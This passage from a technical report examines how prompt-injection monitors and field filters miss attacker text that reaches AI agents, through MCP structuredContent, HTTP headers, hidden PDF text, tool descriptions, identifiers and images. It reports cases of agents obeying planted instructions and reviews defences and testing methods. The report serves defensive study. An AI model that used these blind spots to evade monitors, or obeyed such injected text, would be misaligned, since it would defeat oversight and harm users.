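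Later, Li and Craver (2011) found in *A square-root law for active wardens* that when no secret key protects a hidden channel, the number of errors needed to disrupt it grows no faster than the square root of the length of the data hiding it. If the data becomes 100 times longer, the warden needs only about ten times as many changes. This helps defenders when the receiver has to recover the message from small details that the warden can disturb. It helps less against prompt injections, because a model can usually still understand a plainly worded instruction after someone has changed a few of its letters.

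### A receiver that has agreed to nothing

Kemmerer notes that using a covert channel requires the sender and receiver to collude, and according to Gligor, how much the channel can carry depends on the code they have agreed to use. A single digit can then stand for a long message, because the receiver already has the possible messages and needs to learn only which one applies.

An attacker has no such agreement with the model, but they share ordinary language, which the model learned in training. A field is therefore dangerous mainly when it can hold text that the model will understand and might act on. So a UUID and a 100-character sentence can carry similar amounts of information but pose very different risks. More capable models can make sense of more kinds of text, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model will ignore whatever a person would find unreadable.

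Capacity is still useful as an upper bound on how many different inputs an outsider can create. If a field accepts n values and the rest of the model's input stays the same, that number is at most n. If the field accepts only eight values, a developer can put each one into a test record, run the agent several times and check what it does. Two such fields give 64 combinations, which are still few enough to test. Nobody can test all 2¹²² UUIDs or every possible sentence, so developers need other evidence that fields accepting them are safe.

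The bound limits how many messages an outsider can send, but not how much damage one of them can do, so the risk also depends on what the agent is able to do. If customers can set a flag that marks an invoice as approved, and the agent pays every approved invoice, one bit is enough to cause a loss. An injection classifier probably wouldn't catch this even if it scored the flag, because the flag contains false data rather than an instruction. A 500-character field has a capacity of nearly 3,300 bits, but it may do little harm if the agent can only draft replies that a member of staff checks before sending.

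### Formats that software enforces and formats it guesses

The capacities in the table also depend on software enforcing each format. Lampson required the same for covert channels, where the operating system must ensure that the program keeps to the customer's specification. A field has a capacity of 122 bits only if something rejects every value that isn't a valid random UUID. If the database instead accepts any text of exactly 36 characters, the length of a UUID in its usual written form, the capacity is about 237 bits, even if every value so far has been a UUID. Without a limit on length, the capacity has no useful bound.

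StackOne's field filter guesses a string's format but doesn't enforce it. The capacity of a skipped string therefore depends on how many different strings the filter would skip, including any it mistakes for identifiers, and a developer can't calculate that number from the definition of a UUID.

Field names are also an unreliable guide to capacity. A key such as "created_at" suggests a date, but a JSON record can hold any string under that key. If the supplier's own database column accepts only dates, the supplier can safely treat the field as carrying a few bits. When the record comes from another company's service, that is safe only if the supplier's software checks that the value is a date before passing it to the model.

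## Which uninspected fields reach the model

A field that can hold a sentence is a risk only if the agent's software passes it to the model. Programs differ in what they pass on, so a field that the filter skips may reach the model in one agent but not in another. Documentation, source code and simple tests can usually show whether a model receives a field, and surveys of websites and emails can show whether people have put instructions in it. Neither is enough to show that a filter has let an attack through, which requires tracing an instruction past the filter to an agent that followed it.

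### Which parts of a tool result the model gets

When a tool returns a record as both JSON and text, Model Context Protocol's current specification, from July 2026, puts the JSON copy in the result's "structuredContent" field and the text copy in its "content" field, along with any images, audio or links. The specification lets the client decide which field the model gets.

Clients have made different choices. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey, compared the source code of 19 open-source clients, counting two versions of one project separately. For cases where a server returns both parts with different text, the table shows what the survey's findings mean for a monitor that reads only one.

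| What the client gives the model | Clients | If the monitor reads only content | If the monitor reads only structuredContent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only content | 10 | No gap | The model gets unchecked content |
| Only structuredContent | 4 | The model gets an unchecked record | No gap |
| Both parts | 5 | The model gets an unchecked record | The model gets unchecked content |

The content and structuredContent parts of a tool result can differ a great deal. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers of ChatGPT apps includes a sample search tool that puts only the number of results in the content part and the results in structuredContent. ChatGPT passes both to the model, so a monitor that scored only the content part would miss every result. Eight of the 22 popular servers examined in *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey* avoid this problem by returning their data only as JSON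 text in the content part.

Closed-source clients are harder to survey, but a user can test them from outside. In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, Beno (2026) used a test server that put a different random marker in each part of a tool result, then asked the model to repeat every marker it had received. In the coding program Cursor, three models repeated only the marker from the content part. Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app passed structuredContent to the model, giving it priority when both parts were present.

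A model that repeats a random marker must have received it. A missing marker is weaker evidence, because the model could have received it and left it out, but Beno got the same result in repeated runs and after restarting Cursor. Cursor's chat window displayed the JSON record even when the model had received nothing, so the window doesn't reliably show what the model receives.

Suppose the bakery supplier's server returns a one-line summary as `content` and the full customer record as `structuredContent`, and its monitor reads only `content`. If the supplier switches from Cursor, which gives the model only the summary, to Claude Code, which gives it the full record, the model will read the whole record, including the notes, without the monitor having checked any of it.

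Model Context Protocol is stricter about requests than about tool results. A client can copy some of a tool's arguments into headers so that a firewall or other intermediary can handle the request without reading its body. The protocol's draft schema defines an error that a server returns when it rejects a request because the header and body disagree. The protocol only recommends that the two parts of a tool result match. In May 2026, according to Beno, its maintainers deferred a proposal to clarify which part the model should get.

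Servers can also label content as meant for the user, the model or both. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) describes these labels as hints that clients can use to filter what they pass on. A monitor that skips content labelled for the user is safe only if the client withholds that content from the model.

Error messages also need checking, because they may repeat text that an outsider submitted. The specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so it can correct its request and try again. Pydantic's integration with Defender doesn't check the messages a tool raises when it fails.

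### Metadata meant only for the application

A tool result can have a third part, "_meta", for metadata. ChatGPT sends this part only to the app's component, the interactive display inside the chat, and never to the model. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives the same general rule. A filter can therefore safely skip "_meta" in ChatGPT, and developers can use the field to keep large or private data out of the model's context.

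The protocol's schema describes _meta only as additional metadata and doesn't forbid clients from passing it to a model. Several clients in the open-source survey convert the entire tool result to text for the model. The survey covers only the two main parts of the result, but a client that copies everything may well copy _meta too. Developers who use such a client should test whether the model receives _meta before they exclude it from scanning.

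Clients also differ in whether they pass this metadata to the app. In the forum thread *MCP Apps*, a developer reports that Claude Desktop passes _meta to the app but a recent version of Cursor doesn't, so the developer's charts and tables don't appear there. Moving the data into structuredContent would work around this, but some clients would then give the data to the model.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* shows how an app can add text to the model's context, such as a list of the items in a shopping cart. In another example, the app adds the full transcript of a recording and then sends a short request in the user's name. The transcript contains the words of everyone who spoke on the recording, and some of them may be outsiders. A classifier that screens only tool results would not receive the transcript, so the application needs a separate check on anything the app adds.

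ChatGPT also makes a smaller exception for a summary that the app's developer can write in the metadata of the file that defines the component. ChatGPT gives this summary to the model when the component loads. A customer can't write to that field, but the developer may work for another company.

### Tool descriptions and schemas

A client requests each server's list of tools and adds the tool descriptions to the model's context. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a malicious server can therefore influence a model even if the agent never calls any of that server's tools. A classifier that screens only tool results would run too late to catch a malicious description. Amazon Bedrock's filters, when attached to a Converse call, skip tool definitions.

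The bakery supplier's customers can't write tool descriptions, but a server's operator can, so outsiders can write to this field whenever a company connects its agent to someone else's server. The specification recommends that tool names have no spaces and at most 128 characters, but descriptions are free text.

Schemas also contain free text. A tool's input schema lists the arguments it accepts, and each argument can have its own description. The output schema describes what the tool returns. OpenAI recommends including one, partly so the model can plan its next call. Beno found that Cursor gives the model the input schema but not the output schema, so the same server can expose more text to the model in one client than in another.

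Reviewing descriptions once, when a company installs a server, may not be enough. The specification lets a server change its list of tools over time. It also lets the list vary with the permissions of the requesting account, so an administrator may review different tools from those the sales staff's agent receives. A client could instead check the descriptions each time it fetches the list, which happens much less often than tool calls.

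### Keys, identifiers and links

Pydantic's integration doesn't check record keys, and keys written by outsiders can reach the model. The structuredContent part can be any JSON value, and a client that sends the record to the model as JSON includes its keys. A server can publish an output schema that lists the keys it uses, and the specification recommends that clients validate records against it. JSON Schema, the format for these schemas, allows extra keys by default, so validation keeps out unexpected keys only if the schema forbids them.

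There is little public evidence of attacks through keys. Khodayari and Acharya found 1,716 injections in JSON objects on web pages, mostly in descriptions that site owners write for search engines. But their counts don't separate injections in keys from those in values, and a classifier would normally check the values.

Identifiers reach the model because it needs them for later calls. The specification's non-binding guidance on designing identifiers recommends making them opaque and suggests random UUIDs for servers without logins. But the protocol defines identifiers as ordinary strings, so a monitor can't use the protocol to tell which strings are safe to skip. Some identifiers also contain names that people chose. A file's address, for example, usually includes the file's name.

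The same applies to dates. The schema recommends a standard format for the time a piece of content last changed, but doesn't require it.

In the protocol, a link to a file or other resource can include a name, title and description as well as its address. Under the schema, clients can use the description as a hint to the model. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) showed in a test environment that instructions in the titles, metadata and snippets of automatic link previews can make an agent send out private data. StackOne's field filter skips URLs but probably still keeps a title or description written as a sentence for inspection, so the main risk is the address itself.

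### Response headers

A web server sends headers with every page, which give details such as the page's format and the date it last changed. Browsers don't show these headers to readers. The site's operator can add any header and put any text in it.

In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) searched 217,097,223 responses for headers addressed to AI systems. The sample was about 10% of the pages that the non-profit archive Common Crawl collected in September 2026. Andrews found such headers on 7,959 sites. Most of these sites (7,271) pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sent injection attempts, 22 of which Andrews classifies as pranks.

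Whether the model receives a header depends on the tool that fetches the page. Many tools return only the page's text, while others return the whole response, including the headers. Andrews found that Claude Code received the headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was working. Three Claude models noticed the test headers and didn't act on them by default. But when the user asked them to do whatever the site directed, they complied in seven of nine runs. The test was small and the prompt unusually permissive, but it shows that a model that doesn't act on an instruction in one task may follow it in another.

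Khodayari and Acharya reported far more header injections, 7,887 of the 15,387 in their study. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) gives two reasons to be careful with that share. The researchers accepted every header match as an injection by rule but reviewed matches in page text. They also searched specifically for known injection phrases in two services that scan internet-connected machines, and added the results.

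The Common Crawl part of the study avoids the second problem. At least 5,408 of its 12,075 injections, or about 45%, were in headers written by site operators, so header injections were common even there. But all the injections by site operators came from 179 hosts, since an operator who adds a header to one page often adds it to thousands. Andrews counted sites instead of injections and covered less than a fifth as many pages, so finding only 30 sites doesn't contradict the earlier study.

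Neither study gives a full count. Khodayari and Acharya searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed unfamiliar wording. A site could also send an injection only to particular agents. Andrews found 139 sites that already classify whether a visitor is an AI bot and record the result in their headers.

The injected headers found so far seem to have had little effect. In Khodayari and Acharya's tests, which asked models to summarise pages containing injections, models that received the full response, including headers, followed the injection in two or three of 1,300 runs (0.2%). But about a quarter of these runs failed, mostly because the response was too long for the model, so the low rate is not good evidence that models resist injections in headers. The most serious examples that trackr.live reviewed, including instructions for making payments, were in the pages themselves.

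A monitor can't reliably identify these injections from a header's name. In Andrews's data, matching on names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 sites. It's simpler for the fetching tool to drop headers the agent doesn't need and send the remaining values to the classifier.

### Files written for AI agents

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short guide to the site. It is a proposed convention, and no agent has to read it. In Andrews's header study, 6,989 sites sent a header pointing agents to such a file.

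Injections in these files are very rare. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files, including some llms-full.txt files, which are a longer version, and found injections in a few. In a follow-up to Andrews, Signals Corps read the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two. Khodayari and Acharya found 284 injections in other files that sites publish for software, such as lists of their pages, but these came from only 13 sites.

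Agents also seem to rarely read llms.txt files. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 28% published one, and 97% of those files received no requests during the study period. That would limit the harm from an injection, although a pointer in a header could lead more agents to the file.

An llms.txt file consists of ordinary text, so a field filter like StackOne's should pass it to the classifier. The file is more likely to go uninspected because a developer labels a supplier's official guide as trusted and skips it, or because the longer version exceeds a size limit such as Defender's default of 10,000 words. Plugins produce about two thirds of llms.txt files. If a plugin copies page titles from a site where strangers can post, the file could contain text that the site's owner never wrote.

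### Text that people cannot see

A document can contain text that doesn't appear on the page. A PDF, for instance, can store machine-readable text separately from the visible characters, for search and screen readers.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with two versions of an algebra quiz. Both showed the same five questions and optional challenge, but the text layer of one also contained a sixth question and several other requests. Howard asked Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, for a complete set of worked answers. Both assistants correctly solved the hidden question when given the altered quiz, and neither added a question when given the ordinary one.

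Both assistants noted that the sixth question wasn't on the printed page, and neither carried out most of the other hidden requests, such as one for a cryptographic signature. They therefore resisted the requests that looked like instructions to an AI but accepted one that looked like part of the task. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

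An injection classifier might not have helped, because a quiz question contains no attack wording and would have been harmless on the printed page. The software would have had to detect that the question was missing from the page the teacher could see.

People have already used hidden text in real attacks. Of the 4,608 injections that Khodayari and Acharya found in ordinary page elements, 2,939 remained when they reloaded the pages, and 92% of those were hidden from readers. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails tried to deceive the recipient in the usual way and also hid instructions for an assistant that summarises email. Barracuda didn't report how widespread the campaign was or show that any assistant had followed the instructions.

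A monitor may receive text that people can't see along with the rest of a document, but it can miss that text if it and the model use different software to read the document. For example, a monitor that checks an image of the page will miss hidden text that the model gets from the text layer. Extracting the text once and giving both the same copy avoids this. Barracuda also recommends removing hidden elements before the content reaches the AI system.

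### Images and attachments

In the Model Context Protocol, images are part of a tool result's content, and the schema describes them as provided to or from a language model. At least two open-source clients, Cline and Roo Code, pass images as well as text to the model. An outsider can supply an image wherever a service accepts uploads or attachments.

Text classifiers can't read instructions in a picture, so including the image's data in their input doesn't help. The data also looks like the long random strings that field filters are designed to drop. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens images up to its size limit, while Pydantic's integration doesn't decode them. The large surveys of web injections searched text, so they don't measure how often people hide instructions in pictures.

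Attachments may also need checking after the agent opens them. In the phishing campaign Barracuda reported, the attachment was password-protected, which prevented ordinary security software from scanning it, and the email included the password. An agent with permission to open attachments could use the same password. Its software should therefore send the opened document to the monitor, since scanning the closed file would have found nothing.

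### Whether a field filter has let an attack through

No public report seems to describe an attack that succeeded because a field filter skipped the field containing it. Proving such a case would require a log of what the filter dropped and what the model received, along with evidence that the agent followed the injected instruction. It would also require showing that the same classifier flags the attack when given the full record, because otherwise the classifier might have missed the attack even without the filter.

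The lack of reported injections through skipped fields is only weak evidence that none have happened. The filter raises no alarm about a field it skips, and the operator may have no record of which ones it skipped. An investigator could find that an agent followed an injection without discovering why the filter missed it.

The closest public evidence comes from *Kill-Chain Canaries*, a study by Wang and Zhang that trackr.live summarises. They ran 950 tests on five leading models, tracking a marked injection from when a model received it to when an agent acted on it. Each of the four defences failed on at least one route because it didn't cover the channel that carried the injection. The attackers didn't have to adapt to the defences. This supports the general concern that filters and models read different content, but trackr.live's account doesn't attribute any of the failures to a field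 filter.

StackOne's filter would probably have sent many of the injections people have found to the classifier. Those in headers and hidden text are mostly plain sentences, and the filter is designed to keep sentences wherever they appear. Rules based on field names are more likely to skip these injections. For example, Defender's pattern scan reads only fields whose names are classed as risky, so it might skip a header called X-AI even if it contained an obvious attack phrase.

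Identifiers, dates and URLs, which StackOne's filter does skip, have the least public evidence of attacks. They may be poor places for an injection, or the evidence may be missing because surveys that search web pages for known phrases don't cover private business records. The source link in the bakery supplier's database, for example, would not appear in any of these studies.

The table summarises the evidence for each class of data. The last column covers only attempts because no class has a public case of an attack getting through a field filter.

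| Data | Can an outsider write it? | Does the model receive it? | Do documented monitors check it? | Evidence of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record keys | Sometimes, if the application uses outsiders' text as keys | Yes, when the client sends the record as JSON | Pydantic's integration doesn't | None found |
| Identifiers | Sometimes, such as file names and chosen account names | Usually, because later calls need them | StackOne's filter skips them | None found |
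| Links | Often | Usually | StackOne's filter skips URLs but should keep titles and descriptions | Laboratory tests of link previews by Lan and colleagues |
| Response headers | Yes, the site's operator | Only if the fetching tool includes them | Depends on what the tool sends to the classifier | Strong: Andrews found attempts on 30 sites, and Khodayari and Acharya found thousands of copies |
| llms.txt files | Yes, the site's operator and sometimes contributors | Only if the agent fetches the file | Usually, unless a source or size rule excludes the file | Strong but rare: a few of Common Crawl's 584,107 files |
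| Tool descriptions and schemas | Yes, if another company runs the server | Descriptions, yes; output schemas in some clients | Bedrock's filters don't in a Converse call | Moderate: Trail of Bits describes the method, but gives no count of real attempts |
| Application-only metadata | Sometimes | Not in ChatGPT, with one documented exception; other clients need testing | Pydantic's integration doesn't check its equivalent | None found |
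| Hidden document text | Yes | Yes, if the software extracts it | Depends on whether the monitor gets the same extracted text | Strong: thousands of web injections and a phishing campaign |
| Images and attachments | Yes | In some clients | Model Armor checks many of them; Pydantic's integration doesn't | None found for images, which text searches can't detect |

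## What tests show about missed attacks

Nobody seems to have published a test of a classifier on the same injections with and without a field filter, including injections in the fields the filter skips. StackOne's comparison used only harmless records, and Liu gave the fifteen classifiers whole tool results. The closest evidence comes from studies of how detection varies with an injection's position in a web page and of whether the planted text reached the agent.

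### Where benchmarks put their injections

Benchmark designers mostly plant injections in text that people write. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the agent program OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with working test accounts for email and chat and a wallet holding a small amount of cryptocurrency. The 169 attacks arrived through seven sources: three group chats, an email inbox, a text file, code repositories and online tutorials. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models the agent used, and every attack sent through a group chat succeeded. *LivePI* sorts attacks by source, not by field, so its results don't separate an email's subject from its body.

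In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) turned three existing tests of agents' usefulness into security tests, covering personal apps, customer service and command-line work. A language model analysed what an agent read during each task and picked places where an outsider could have planted text. The rules barred it from choosing identifiers, timestamps and record keys. The final set has 183 attacks, in places such as email text, product names, cells of data files and comments in configuration files.

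In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to search 28 simulated environments for fields that one operation can write and another can read, much as Kemmerer's matrix does. However, the software considered only free text and left out identifiers and timestamps.

Excluding these fields makes sense if the service generates them, as Wang and colleagues assume. But the rule also excludes identifiers that outsiders choose, such as the account names the bakery supplier imported. A field filter skips many of the same strings, so these benchmarks would show few of the attacks that the filter causes a classifier to miss.

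A benchmark's overall score can hide missed attacks in these fields even when the benchmark includes them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 38,675 web pages with injections into 18 placements. Four of these (paragraphs, users' posts, shared documents and messages) account for 86% of the pages. The five placements most like metadata, which include hidden form fields and comments in the page's code, account for 6.5%. In the test set, they make up 613 of 9,175 pages. If a filter made a detector miss all 613, the overall detection rate would drop by at most 6.7 percentage points. An operator might accept that drop in exchange for fewer false alarms, without noticing that the detector no longer caught any attacks in those five placements.

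Test sets can also miss attacks because of how researchers collect them. Most of the BrowseSafe++ pages came from a browser agent in everyday use. A page entered the collection only if a classifier had flagged it or its text matched one of 25 patterns, so the collection would miss injections in content that neither check examined. None of the 18 placements is a response header, where Khodayari and Acharya found thousands of injections.

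### Detection by position in a web page

The most detailed results by position come from an earlier benchmark of 14,719 pages in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports the average balanced accuracy of more than 20 detectors for each placement. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's detection rate and the share of harmless pages it lets through, so random guessing scores 50%.

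| Placement of the injection | Pages | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data attribute (a value stored for the page's software) | 276 | 91.6% |
| Hidden form field | 104 | 91.6% |
| Comment in the page's code | 127 | 90.9% |
| Hidden text | 169 | 87.4% |
| Descriptive attribute | 105 | 86.8% |
| List item | 9 | 81.3% |
| Paragraph | 1,028 | about 75% |
| Table cell | 2 | 71.1% |
| Footer | 15 | 69.1% |

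The detectors did best on attacks in places that a human reader doesn't see. A filter that skips data attributes would therefore miss some of the attacks that are easiest to detect. If a detector catches no attacks, its balanced accuracy can't exceed 50%, even if it raises no false alarms.

The footer and table-cell figures at the bottom of the table are weak evidence because they rest on a combined 17 pages. The wording also differed by position, because Zhang and colleagues inserted text directly into the hidden places but had a language model blend it into the visible ones. That blending probably accounts for some of the gap between hidden and visible positions.

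The benchmark also has a category of attack that puts the instruction in a link's address. The detectors averaged 84.1% on its 168 pages. They can evidently catch many of these injections when they receive the address, so it is worth measuring how many attacks a filter misses by skipping URLs.

Turning a filter off may not fully restore detection. The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 0.905 on the ordinary test, 0.863 when they withheld whole types of attack from its training, and 0.788 when they withheld placements. A classifier may likewise do badly when it starts receiving a kind of field that its training data never included.

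*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how detectors' confidence holds up on unfamiliar attacks, predicts a smaller effect. It tests injections only at the end of a document and leaves other positions to future work. Its author thinks position is unlikely to matter much because the detectors responded to an injection's content rather than its location. That may be true, but only for text the detector receives.

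A filter could also change how well a detector catches attacks in the fields the filter keeps. Chen and colleagues gave 16 models each page in three text formats, after checking that every format contained the whole injection. One open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three counted. The text around an injection therefore affects whether a detector flags it, and a field filter removes some of that text. Removing it could raise or lower detection, so a test has to count detections gained as well as lost.

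### How agents respond to different positions

How often agents follow an instruction depends on where it appears. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues put the same text in 36 kinds of location across coding, office and everyday tasks. An agent using GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a project's documentation as when they were in its code or data files. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all the successful attacks on one model, Llama 4 Maverick, were in the "About" section of a user's profile.

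These results give some support to vendors who skip metadata, since agents may be less likely to obey text in a field that looks like data. But agents could still obey such text often. Guo and colleagues also found that the pattern varied between agents, so an operator who changes models can't assume it will still hold.

### Whether the text reached the model

Wang and colleagues reran their attacks against agents with eight different defences. One defence, CaMeL, has a model write a program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. No attack succeeded against it, but in 28 of the 48 attacks in the personal-app comparison, and in all 45 command-line attacks, the agent never reached the point where it would have read the planted text.

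The paper therefore reports two success rates. With S successes among N attacks, U of which never reached their position:

net rate = S / N  effective rate = S / (N − U)

The undefended agent in the personal apps has a net rate of 50% (24/48) and an effective rate of about 59% (24/41). No attack tested CaMeL's defence on the command line, so its effective rate there is undefined (0/0). Its net rate of zero is therefore not evidence of protection.

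Even when a test reaches the position of an injection, the model may not receive the injected text. The software that connected CaMeL to the tools sometimes used a structured copy of a result instead of the text that the researchers had altered, so their log could mark an injection as delivered when the model had received the unaltered copy. Wang and colleagues warn that a delivery flag alone does not prove that the relevant model read the text. The same mistake is possible with Model Context Protocol, where one tool result can hold two different versions of the data.

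A test of a field filter could make a blind spot look harmless. If the classifier skips the field and the agent does nothing unusual, the tester may conclude that the model resisted an injection that never reached it. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk in their coding tests by running each task three times without an attack and using only files that the agent opened every time. A tester who controls the application can go further by saving the exact input sent to the model and searching it for the planted text. The search should allow for formatting changes, since line breaks hid some injections from Liu's first search.

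### A paired test of a field filter

A filter test could copy an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who gave an agent the same 1,024 tasks with and without a detector checking its pages, and changed nothing else. The detector reduced the success rate of the original injections from 4.00% to 1.37%, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%. When attackers adapted to the detector, their success rate against the protected agent rose to 84.18%.

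To test a field filter, the tester would keep the classifier on and run the same cases with and without the filter. Existing benchmark cases are enough if they include fields the filter might skip. BrowseSafe++ has hundreds of cases in structured parts of web pages, but a team whose agent reads customer records would need cases in that format. The tester should count only fields that an outsider can write to and that reach the model.

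Because the filter reduces false alarms, an operator who turns it on can lower the threshold and catch more injections in the remaining fields. A comparison at one threshold would miss that benefit, so the tester should set a threshold for each arrangement that gives the same false-positive rate, say 1%, on harmless records that are not part of the test. Chen and colleagues set their thresholds in advance this way. Their low-false-alarm setting produced rates between 0.83% and 1.24% on the test pages, so the actual rates are also worth reporting.

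Suppose a tester has 500 injected records, and 50 of the injections are in identifiers or links. The results might look like this invented example.

| Location of the injection | Cases | Caught without the filter | Caught with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, notes and messages | 450 | 360 (80%) | 365 (81%) |
| Identifiers and links | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| All fields | 500 | 400 (80%) | 365 (73%) |

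The lower threshold slightly improves detection in the text fields, but the filter eliminates detection in the other fields. Neither change is visible in the overall drop of 7 points.

Using the same cases twice also makes the estimate more precise. Let b be the number of cases caught only without the filter, and c the number caught only with it. For n cases, the drop in the detection rate and its approximate 95% margin of error are:

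drop = (b − c) / n  margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 45 and c is 10, the drop is 7 points, plus or minus 2.8. With a separate set of 500 cases for each arrangement, the margin of error would be about 5.2 points.

Each record should also have a harmless copy that is identical except for the injection, as in BrowseSafe++. If the classifier flags both versions, something other than the injection may have triggered it, so the tester shouldn't count the flag as a detection.

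If a filter uses a fixed list of field names, one test case per field shows whether the classifier receives that field. A trained filter may keep one identifier and drop the next, so testing it requires many test examples of each kind of identifier.

### What zero misses can show

A test may find no missed attacks at all, but that doesn't mean the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

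(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, p is about 0.0099. No misses in 300 independent trials therefore still allows a miss rate of about 1%.

| Independent trials with no misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A large test can leave a lot of uncertainty about kinds of attack for which it has few cases. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that filters text and then checks each action before the agent carries it out. It stopped every attack they tried with GPT-5.3-Codex. But LivePI has only four attacks through code repositories, and stopping all four would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% for attacks of that kind. A tester who spreads 300 cases evenly over six classes of field has 50 in each, and stopping all 50 in a class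 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% for that class.

The trials are often less independent than they look. A tester might create 300 cases by placing 10 attack texts in 30 records each. If the classifier always treats a given text the same way, the test contains only 10 independent results, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. The tester could then lower the bound by adding attack texts, but not by adding records.

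The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. If all 300 injections were in the notes field of the bakery supplier's records, a perfect result would limit the plausible miss rate for similar injections in notes, but the classifier could still miss every injection in the source link.

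## Ways to make the filter and the model see the same data

When a filter skips a field that the model reads, developers can withhold the field from the model, restrict what outsiders can put in it, or have a monitor examine it. They can also convert text to one standard form, so that the monitor and the model read the same version, and limit what an agent can do if an injection still gets through.

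### Withholding data that no monitor examined

The simplest approach is to give the model only what the classifier scored. StackOne's package lists the fields its filter dropped, so an application could delete them before passing the record to the model. This takes almost no time and causes no false alarms, but the agent loses the data in those fields.

A more selective approach withholds whatever the task doesn't need. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give the example of an agent that needs one email address but calls a tool that also returns a phone number, a description and comments. Before each call, their software prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its format and any limits on its values, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, a model extracts the data that fits, and the agent receives only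 that extract.

Extraction helps less when the agent needs a whole email. Yu and colleagues therefore added a step that shows the text to a model and checks whether the model responds by calling a tool. If it does, a model removes the part that triggered the call. The table gives results for AgentDojo's strongest attack and for harmless tasks with no attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both steps | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, both steps |
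|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The second step caused much of the loss in usefulness because it sometimes removed information the agent needed. With extraction alone, Qwen3 completed 63.9% of harmless tasks.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a model that reads each full result and removes only what looks like an injection. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 83.0% to 74.1%. Adding a second model to trim unnecessary data from the agent's outgoing requests lowered task completion to 58.4% without further improving security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that the attacks in benchmarks like AgentDojo are weak, so a zero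 success rate doesn't show that the method would stop a determined attacker.

In both methods, a language model reads the untrusted text, so an injection could influence what the model keeps. A fixed rule that deletes a field doesn't have this weakness.

### Giving the model a reference instead of the value

An application can often withhold identifiers and links from the model even when the agent needs them to update records or open pages, because the agent only has to pass these values to another tool, not read them. The application stores the real value and gives the model a short reference, such as "link 1". When the model uses the reference in a tool call, the application substitutes the real value.

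This would solve the bakery supplier's problem with the records it imported from a competitor, where the identifiers are account names that customers chose. The supplier's software can assign each account a number, show the model only the number, and translate it back to the account name when the agent updates the record.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that can label each field separately as trusted or untrusted. It shows the model the trusted fields and replaces each untrusted one with a variable name. For example, the model can forward three emails to a colleague by fetching them and passing the variable that holds them to the messaging tool, without receiving their text.

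On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded when the software kept all untrusted fields hidden. Hiding the fields also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, from 75.0% to 47.5% in the office setting and from 93.3% to 38.1% in the Slack setting. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so every attacked field had the right label. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a developer wrongly trusts a field, which is a likely cause of blind spots in practice.

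A model that receives only references may not have enough information to plan, so SecureClaw (Ma and Schmid, 2026) adds a short summary. For an invoice, the model might get a reference together with the vendor, the amount and the due date. Fixed rules produce the summary by limiting the number of fields, cutting text after 512 characters, and replacing email addresses, account numbers and links with tokens. A separate program looks up the real values only after verifying approval for the exact action the agent proposed.

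With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SecureClaw reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%. These figures cover the whole system, including its approval of actions, so they don't isolate the effect of references. An instruction fits easily into 512 characters, so a classifier should still score the text in the summary.

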